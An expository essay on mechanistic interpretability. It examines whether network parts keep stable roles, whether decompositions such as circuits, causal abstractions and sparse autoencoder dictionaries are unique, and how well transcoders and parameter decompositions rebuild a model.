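Parts that follow fixed rules can seem to take on new roles when other parts fail. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for "Mary", and a later head always subtracts a third of what earlier heads add. With both heads on, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Without the first head, it is 0 − 0 = 0, so ablating that head lowers the score by 2, not by the 3 it added. The measured importance of the later head changes too, even though its rule stays the same. Switching it off raises the score by 1 if the first head is on, and does nothing if the first head is off.

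*Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall and colleagues, describes two heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit that normally lower the score for "Mary" in response to what the Name Mover Heads have written. When the Name Mover Heads are turned off, these two heads suppress "Mary" less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair on this task.

Another cause of self-repair is even less like a change of role, because it doesn't involve another part taking over the missing head's job. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before producing scores. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, and ablating a head removes the head's direct effect of 0.5 and shrinks the activations by about 2%. The rescaling then multiplies the scores by about 1.02, so the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may cause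 about 30% of self-repair.

These explanations don't account for all self-repair. Some heads contribute little until others fail, and part of the repair comes from small sets of neurons that differ from prompt to prompt. If these models have parts without stable roles, the unexplained self-repair is a reasonable place to look for them.

### Feature absorption

A dictionary feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on most words that start with S but miss a few. In the missed cases, a more specific feature carries the information about the first letter. David Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

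The cause is the penalty that keeps a sparse autoencoder's descriptions short. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two directions at right angles, and the word "snake" activates both with a strength of 1. As with "cat" and "car", describing the word with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. But if the dictionary tilts its "snake" feature halfway towards "starts with S", that feature alone can describe the word exactly with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which "starts with S" does not activate on "snake".

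Chanin's team compared dictionary features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a property from activations. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as the probes did, and changing the autoencoders' settings reduced absorption without removing it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, measures absorption and notes that it often happens unpredictably. Researchers were still trying to reduce absorption when *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the test from first letters to families of concepts.

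Absorption is strong evidence against trusting a feature's label, but weak evidence that the network's own parts change their roles, because the researchers' method created the unstable part. A probe reads the first letter along one fixed direction for all words, so the network's representation is more consistent than the dictionary's.

### Transfer between prompts and tasks

If parts have stable roles, a circuit found on one set of prompts should often work on others. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. In GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they searched for a separate circuit for each variant, kept the top 5% of connections, and tried each circuit on the other variants.

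| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The boxes task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall result mostly reflects that task. Transfer in only one direction is weak evidence that heads have changed roles, because a circuit consists of the connections that matter most on one set of prompts and may lack some that another set needs. On the prompts about Mary, the original circuit was misleading because it lacked ten connections, although the heads worked as before. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

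A circuit that works on every prompt may still combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts about boxes and searched for one circuit. The circuit they found passed the usual test, scoring 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the search had joined two mechanisms into one circuit.

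Circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences, so that the answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D. They varied only how common the words in the sequences were in the models' training data. In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 37% of their combined connections. But circuits from two searches on words of similar frequency shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search itself.

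Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that seemed specific to one frequency range and added them to a core that all the circuits shared. Accuracy on the other ranges rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the range the connections came from. They also swapped activations between prompts with common and rare words. In the four larger models, the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models copy common and rare words in the same way. But switching between common and rare words is a small change of context, and copying is an unusually mechanical task.

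Parts also recur across tasks. In GPT-2 medium, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit shared 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether such sharing means that two tasks use the same method. They studied six tasks in five models and measured how often parts recurred from prompt to prompt. They also compared how much a task was damaged by removing its own circuit and by removing another task's.

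| Size of part | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's prompts (median) | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and blocks of neurons | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Large parts recur but matter about equally for every task. Neurons are more task-specific, but few recur within a task. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

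Neither row shows whether roles are stable. A neuron that always stood for France would matter only in prompts about France, so it would rarely recur even though its role never changed. A block of neurons might recur in every prompt because its thousands of neurons do different things each time. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts that all six tasks shared were such blocks. Attention heads may be more specialised. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that circuits for grammar and arithmetic in Gemma-9B overlapped by about 20% when they included weaker heads, but hardly at all when they included only the strongest.

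To tell whether a shared part keeps its role, researchers have to compare its outputs across contexts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) does this for attention heads that represent which task a prompt poses. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads, and the shared heads produced the same outputs for both styles. When different tasks shared a head, however, it often produced distinct outputs for each. These heads therefore keep their role when the wording changes, but any rule that describes their outputs across tasks would have to include the task as an input.

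### Binding

A network also has to represent which property belongs to which object, and a sum of features can't do this. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a layer just adds a direction for "duck" to a direction for "capybara", the result is the same when the capybara is on the duck.

One solution is to transform each animal's activations according to its position before adding them:

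r = Ax + By,

where x is the animal on top, y is the one underneath, and A and B are fixed tables of weights. Suppose "duck" is (1, 0) and "capybara" is (0, 1). Let A copy its input into the first two of four activations, and let B copy its input into the last two. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). "Duck" now has two directions, one for each position. A sparse autoencoder would probably list both, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A researcher who found only one of them might think that the network often failed to notice ducks, although A and B work the same way in every scene.

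Networks might also use arbitrary tags, which Feng and Steinhardt (2023) called ID vectors. Suppose a prompt says that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C. The network could add one vector to its representations of "key" and "D", and another to those of "rose" and "C". To answer a question about what box D contains, it would retrieve the object with the same tag as "D". Wattenberg and Viégas explain that such a vector encodes information by reference and may not correspond to anything in the input or output.

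In this case, two things with the same tag always belong together, but the tag itself has no fixed meaning. The tag that joins a key to a box in one prompt might join a duck to a colour in the next. This contradicts the strongest claim about compositionality in networks, that their parts have fixed contents, but the mechanism is still simple. Researchers who look only for directions with fixed meanings would miss it.

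In real models, parts may keep their role less consistently. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of eight objects and varied which one the prompt asked about. The circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The further apart two positions were, the less their circuits overlapped. If the model used the same lookup for every position, its circuits should have transferred better.

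### Phrases and layers

The meaning of a phrase might also form in different places in different prompts. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (EACL 2026) looked for a layer at which models have combined pieces of text into larger units. A model may read "mammal" as three tokens, "m", "amm" and "al". If a layer already treats these as one word, replacing their three sets of activations with their average should do little harm. Aljaafari and colleagues did this for words and phrases at various depths in eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much averaging the tokens of each word reduced the models' accuracy at naming the word that fits a definition.

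| Model | Near the first layer | A quarter of the way through | Three quarters of the way through | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 9.2% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5% | 16.2% | 31.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-3B | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% |

There is no layer at which every model clearly switches from processing pieces to processing wholes. Combining whole phrases sharply reduced performance when the models had to give a synonym or a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably compose meaning at any fixed layer.

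The method can't fully separate this from damage caused by averaging, which shortens the text and gives later layers activations unlike those they received in training. The results also depended heavily on how tokens were combined. Keeping only a word's last token a quarter of the way through the model lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy by 95%, compared with 6% for averaging. The small losses at the last layer are weak evidence about composition, because hardly any computation remains for the averaging to disturb.

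Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns where composition happens, not whether parts have stable roles. A model could combine the pieces of "mammal" in an early layer and those of a long phrase in a late layer, using heads that follow the same rules each time. But a researcher could not then read the meaning of every phrase from a single layer.

### Separating a rule from a list of cases

An experiment could test whether a part follows a short rule that includes context or needs a separate description for each context. Unlike the semantic Bell tests, it would have to look inside the model. Researchers would predict the effects of interventions in contexts they hadn't used to write the description. It could work as follows:

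1. Choose a part and a set of contexts that vary in several ways. Eight positions in a list, four sentence templates and two orders of names give 64 contexts.
2. Use half of the contexts to write three descriptions of the part: a single label that ignores context, a short rule that includes position, template and order, and a separate label for each context.
3. Fix the descriptions, and use them to predict what happens in the other 32 contexts when the part's activation comes from a different context.
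4. Make the swaps twice, once with later parts frozen and once with them free to respond, so that self-repair can't hide the part's own effect.

If position, template and order each had a separate effect, the rule would need only 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 entries. Labeling each context separately would take 64, and the 32 labels written in advance would predict nothing about the other contexts. So if the short rule predicts the new swaps, the part has a stable role that depends on context. If the rule fails, and every attempt to repair it adds about one entry per new context, the part has no stable role over that range.

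The new contexts should include unfamiliar elements as well as new combinations of familiar ones. Vegner and colleagues recommend a similar distinction in tests of language, between familiar words in new combinations and familiar words in grammatical positions they never occupied in training. A rule that passes only the easier test, with new combinations, may be a compact list of cases.

The experiment also needs networks for which researchers already know the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table when given another. Ablations showed that six of these networks used different groups of parts for the two rules, and the team's circuit comparisons detected the difference. To check the new experiment, researchers would also need a network that used the same part for both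 rules.

The prompts about boxes in Qwen2.5-7B would be a demanding first case. Researchers could write a rule for the relevant heads using questions about the first, third, fifth and seventh objects, then use it to predict the effects of swaps for the second, fourth, sixth and eighth. If the predictions were accurate, position would be an input to a stable rule, despite the fall from 0.93 to 0.27. If each position needed its own description, the heads would fit Ryle's view of words, because they would make no single contribution that could be extracted.

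## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Even if a network's parts keep their roles in every context, researchers might divide the network in several ways and find that each resulting explanation passes their tests. An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence rules out the alternatives, and the tests researchers commonly use often fail to do so.

### Every circuit in a very small network

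In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. They deleted parts of it in every possible combination and checked whether what remained still gave the right answers. It did in 85 cases, so the network contained 85 working circuits.

They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. A gate outputs 0 or 1 but an activation can be any number, so they tried every way of dividing a neuron's activations into "off" and "on". Suppose a neuron's activations on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the neuron computes "x₁ or x₂". With a cut-off of 1.5 it outputs x₁, and with a cut-off of 2.5 it computes "x₁ and x₂". Some of these readings are inconsistent with later neurons, because each gate's output has to follow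 from the outputs of the gates before it. The circuits still had about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

These tests are fairly weak. A circuit that works alone may not be what the whole network relies on. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, one component gives the right answer alone and two others give it together, but the full network combines all six components. An interpretation also counts as consistent if it fits the network's activations on ordinary inputs, so the test doesn't require intervening on the network.

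### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction sets a stricter test. An algorithm counts as an account of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents this theory as a foundation for the whole field.

The main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. If the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square, the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then checks whether the two results are the same.

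To test whether a network works this way, a researcher guesses which activations hold the result of the first comparison. The researcher then runs the network on another input, in which the first pair doesn't match, and copies those activations into the original run. In the algorithm, the same swap makes both comparisons "no match", so the answer changes to "true". The network's answer should change to "true" as well. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

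Méloux and colleagues also applied this test to their exclusive-or network. They wrote down two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for groups of neurons that matched their steps. Both algorithms reached an accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 perfect ways of matching them to the network. They then repeated both searches on networks of different sizes that had learned various logic gates.

| Search | Exclusive-or network | Two neurons per hidden layer (median) | Five neurons per hidden layer (median) |
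|---|---|---|---|
| Find circuits, then interpret them | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose algorithms, then locate them | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

None of these networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Richer tasks may therefore allow fewer explanations, but they don't obviously narrow them to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 working circuits.

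Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. In the exclusive-or network with the output h₁ − 2h₂, one explanation is that h₁ counts the inputs that are on. Another is that h₁ records only whether at least one input is on, so that the network computes "at least one, but not both". The second is a less detailed version of the first, with the counts 1 and 2 merged. Both correctly predict the result of every possible swap if any output above 0.5 counts as a 1. Comparing exact outputs would separate them, because copying h₂ from (0, 1) into (1, 1) produces a 2, which only the counting explanation predicts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses another kind of duplication by grouping together all the circuits that share an interpretation.

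### Any algorithm in any network

Many researchers think networks store information along directions rather than in separate neurons. So before swapping activations, they apply an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of the same length. They swap entries in the new list and then convert it back into activations. Most use linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones.

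Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the map can be anything. Any algorithm for a task then perfectly matches any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs could be listed one after another, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
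4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map itself can compute what the algorithm computes. Under the second assumption, the input can be identified from the activations, so the map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate results from that input and write them into its list. Under the third, the map can turn any swapped list back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The match is therefore mostly evidence of what the map can compute, and gives almost no information about the network. Janssen and Zadrozny's results about language are similar, since almost any language can be made compositional if its grammar or meanings can be chosen freely.

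Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using the task of working out who receives something. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy on swaps reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the largest model, the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

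Restricting researchers to linear maps therefore makes the results somewhat more meaningful, but Sutter and colleagues couldn't find a principled justification for the restriction. A linear map will miss anything the network stores non-linearly. It can also find too much. In some cases linear maps scored higher on swaps than the model did on the task itself, and *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for.

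A more promising restriction is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This test doesn't require any assumption about how networks store information. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three more restrictions: matching each step to a separate group of variables, checking for influences that the account leaves out, and changing several variables at once. These restrictions make contrived maps harder to construct, but not impossible.

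### Different neurons with the same effect

Language models perform far more demanding tasks than logic gates, so explanations of them might be less ambiguous. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with one to two billion parameters on two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

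Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to flip the answer. This can happen when neurons' effects simply add up, so it isn't enough to show that the models lack a single correct circuit. Suppose the answer flips when neurons push it by more than 4.5 units, and four neurons push it by 3, 3, 2 and 2. Five of the six possible pairs are then enough, including pairs that don't overlap, and the same four numbers explain all five. Yavuz's neurons behaved much like this. Adding up their individual effects and reducing the total by about a fifth accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, so a single account of what each neuron contributed largely explains why several groups were sufficient.

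The smallest sufficient group can also be unique. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the attention heads that carry the answer in the indirect-object task. They studied five models that had the same design as GPT-2 small and differed from one another only in their random starting weights. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads, as did some of the five models when the heads had to reproduce more of the behaviour. The set that a search finds therefore depends on how strict this requirement is.

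### Dictionaries of different sizes

The same question applies to the features found by sparse autoencoders. Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be split further. They tested eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for the larger Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

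The test for completeness was to insert entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an entry improved the reconstruction of the network's activations, the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was now counted twice. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, so no dictionary was clearly big enough.

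But large dictionaries also contained entries that could be split. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a 49,152-entry dictionary, to see whether a few simpler directions could rebuild each one. The entry for Albert Einstein split into components including science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's components, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, however, so many entries were probably more than combinations of simpler ones.

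Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Large ones contain compounds, because the penalty on active features favors a single "Einstein" entry over several general ones. This is a problem with the method, and the network might still have canonical units that another method could find, though Leask and colleagues are unsure whether it does. For now, they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

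### Readable features in random networks

Readability alone may not be a good reason to prefer one dictionary over another. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found readable features in networks that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to judge whether the right words were marked in other texts.

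In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control experiment that gave each word new random activations every time it appeared. This suggests that the structure comes from the text and that random weights preserve it. A random network still processes a word in much the same way each time, so a dictionary can learn an entry for that word, and "responds to this word" accurately describes that entry.

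In a January 2026 revision of the paper, Heap and colleagues also report a measure that does distinguish trained models from random ones, which is how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words. In trained models, the activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, but in random models most features stayed tied to one word or a few. The researchers conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has captured something the network learned, but not that dictionaries for trained models are meaningless.

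### One decomposition or several

Some researchers respond to these results by looking for stricter criteria. Sharkey and colleagues describe the goal with a metaphor from Plato, "carving neural networks at their joints". Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation would be a decomposition of this kind. Others have tried decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. Gauderis and colleagues would choose the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. Preferring short explanations helps, but Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks. They also question why a completely different explanation should be rejected because it involves one more neuron.

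Williams and colleagues think the search for a single correct decomposition is a mistake. As in their reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott, they point to biology, where mechanisms exist at many levels and no level is the true one. They therefore favour explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models for different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

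The comparison with biology supports only part of this. Accounts of cells and of organs fit together, so accepting both is easy. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, which makes the conflict harder to dismiss. They offer a better comparison from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but predict the same results. Physicists can accept both because no experiment could favour either. But if two accounts of a network predict different results for an experiment, at least one prediction is wrong, whatever purpose the account serves.

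### How a pluralist can reject a decomposition

A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows how this works. It finds the larger of two positive numbers using three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is half the sum of the three neurons' values. For the inputs 5 and 3, those values are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. On one account, the network adds the difference between the inputs to their sum and halves the result. On another, h₁ and h₂ together record which input is larger, and the network then outputs that input. Geiger and colleagues derive the second account from the first by merging variables and values, and present it as an abstraction of the network.

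Both accounts give the right answer for every pair of inputs, but copying h₁ and h₂ from one run into another shows that the second account is wrong about how the network gets that answer. For the inputs 3 and 5, h₁ and h₂ are 0 and 2. If a researcher copies these values into the run on 5 and 3, the second account predicts that the network will pick the second number, 3. The network still outputs 5, because it uses only the size of the difference and ignores which number is larger.

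Yavuz found a case in a real model, Qwen3-0.6B, where a researcher could make a similar mistake by concluding that 12 selected neurons recall capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's answers depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

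A pluralist can reject the label "recalls capitals" because it predicts the wrong result for the second intervention. Someone who only wants to make the model less confident could still use these neurons, but that doesn't make the label true. Pluralism is a problem only if people can choose the purpose after seeing the results, because almost any decomposition is useful for some purpose.

### Experiments that could decide

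He and colleagues give a general condition for when experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. They measure how strongly, on average, one trial of the best available experiment favours the true mechanism over the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. If this quantity, D, is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, the average number of trials needed is at least

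ln(1/α)/D,

where α is the accepted risk of error. With a 5% risk, a D of 0.1 requires at least 30 trials, and a D of 0.001 about 3,000.

Whether a network has one correct decomposition depends on which experiments researchers are allowed to run. He and colleagues describe two small networks that respond identically to every input, although signals loop back in one and only move forward in the other. Testing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct one after about 17 trials. The team also certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The claims were about how many attention heads carry an answer, which is easier to establish than what the heads represent.

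The networks of Méloux and colleagues would be good for testing whether only one decomposition remains, because researchers can list so many of the candidates. They could run swaps for which two candidates predict different results, then discard the candidates that predict the wrong result. The tests should compare exact outputs, so the candidates should include arithmetic as well as logic gates. If the remaining candidates are all the same account at different levels of detail, the network has one correct decomposition. If some divide the network differently and no intervention can distinguish them, choosing between them is a matter of convenience, as it is in classical mechanics.

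Nobody can list all the candidate decompositions of a large language model. But several teams could decompose the same model independently, publish their predictions, and then run the interventions whose results they predicted differently.

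## Whether the parts add up to the whole

Even if experiments singled out one decomposition of a network, it might still leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained. The most direct test is to rebuild the network from the described parts and see how well it works. A more demanding test is to use the parts to predict what the network will do on untried inputs.

### The replacement test

To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a language model up to some layer, replace that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and run the remaining layers. They measure the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

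How good a reconstruction looks depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the reconstruction, and rises to 12 when the layer's activations are all set to zero. The reconstruction avoids 9 points of the 10-point increase, so researchers can report that it recovers 90% of the loss. But a rise from 2 to 3 can undo most of a model's training, because loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later. A stricter measure is the share of the model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 10% for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries replaced a single layer.

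Circuit tracing, the method behind the Texas and California experiment, replaces every layer of neurons at once and keeps the original attention heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, report these results for their largest transcoders:

| | 18-layer test model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token (average) | 88 | 235 |
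| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The rebuilt 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could well be higher. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% agreement for GPT-2 Small.

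To explain a model's response to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each layer's output that the features miss, as an "error node", and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because the error nodes supply the difference. So they also measure how much of the influence on the answer comes from the prompt through features rather than from error nodes. In one representative graph the share was 61%, compared with 37% for a version whose features each wrote to only one layer.

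Sometimes the error nodes hide everything of interest. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph showed a feature marking B as correct, but not how Claude knew this, because that step depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to.

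These gaps help explain why the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts, a rough judgement by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They add that their published examples are successes and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone understands a quarter of what Claude does.

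### The same answers by another route

A rebuilt model can match the original's output but compute it differently. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the corrected 18-layer model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

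*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a small network with a known mechanism to show that the transcoders used in circuit tracing can represent a chain of steps as several one-step shortcuts. It also shows that the penalty on active features can encourage this.

A made-up network shows how. Its first layer computes a, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both on. Its second layer computes b, which is 1 if a and x₃ are both on. An accurate transcoder has one feature for a and another for b, and both are active when all three inputs are on. But a transcoder feature can write to several layers, so a different pair of features also works:

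- **Feature 1** is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes both a and b.
- **Feature 2** is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1), and it writes only a.

This pair gives the right values of a and b for every input and never has more than one feature active, so the penalty favours it. But a researcher reading the features would conclude that the network computes b directly from the inputs, when it actually computes b from a.

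A bias towards shortcuts would tend to hide the intermediate step through Texas in the Dallas graph rather than create a false one, and interventions on Claude itself support that step. The weaker path from Dallas straight to "Austin" is more doubtful, because the bias could create such a path.

Goodfire's replication found a related mismatch. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should complete the year with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had earlier found neurons that favour endings later than whatever starting year the prompt gives. Some of the replication's most influential transcoder features also responded to larger numbers in ordinary text, but their direct effects hardly depended on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Several such features might together produce the right comparison, but "greater than" would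 then describe what the group does rather than what any one feature does.

### Splitting the weights

Transcoders describe a network using functions of a different form from its own. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing the network's weights. In the most recent versions, researchers write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ.

Each piece uvᵀ measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum equal the weights whatever the pieces are, so this exact sum is not evidence that the pieces are real mechanisms. The evidence comes from switching pieces off to check whether the network needs only a few of them on any given input.

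| Method | What training minimises | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025) | The mismatch with the original weights, the output error when only the most influential components are on, and the complexity of each component | Toy models |
| Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025) | The number of pieces needed per input, and the output error when the other pieces are reduced by random amounts | Toy models and one layer of GPT-2 small |
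| Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026) | The same as SPD, plus the error under the most damaging reductions it can find, and a penalty on pieces that are needed too often | A whole language model with 67 million parameters |

In VPD, a method developed by Bushnaq and colleagues, a second network estimates each piece's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay fully on, but turning pieces with importance 0 partly or fully off, in any combination, should hardly change the output.

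This requirement is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other, as in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, the output stays the same when both are removed but changes when only one is, so VPD should count both as important. The requirement also makes VPD less likely to produce narrow pieces for particular inputs, because those pieces would distort the output whenever they were switched on for other inputs. When the researchers raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

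The main decomposition split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and 205 were needed on an average token. The table shows how well the model worked without the remainder Δ.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, with the less important ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
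| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

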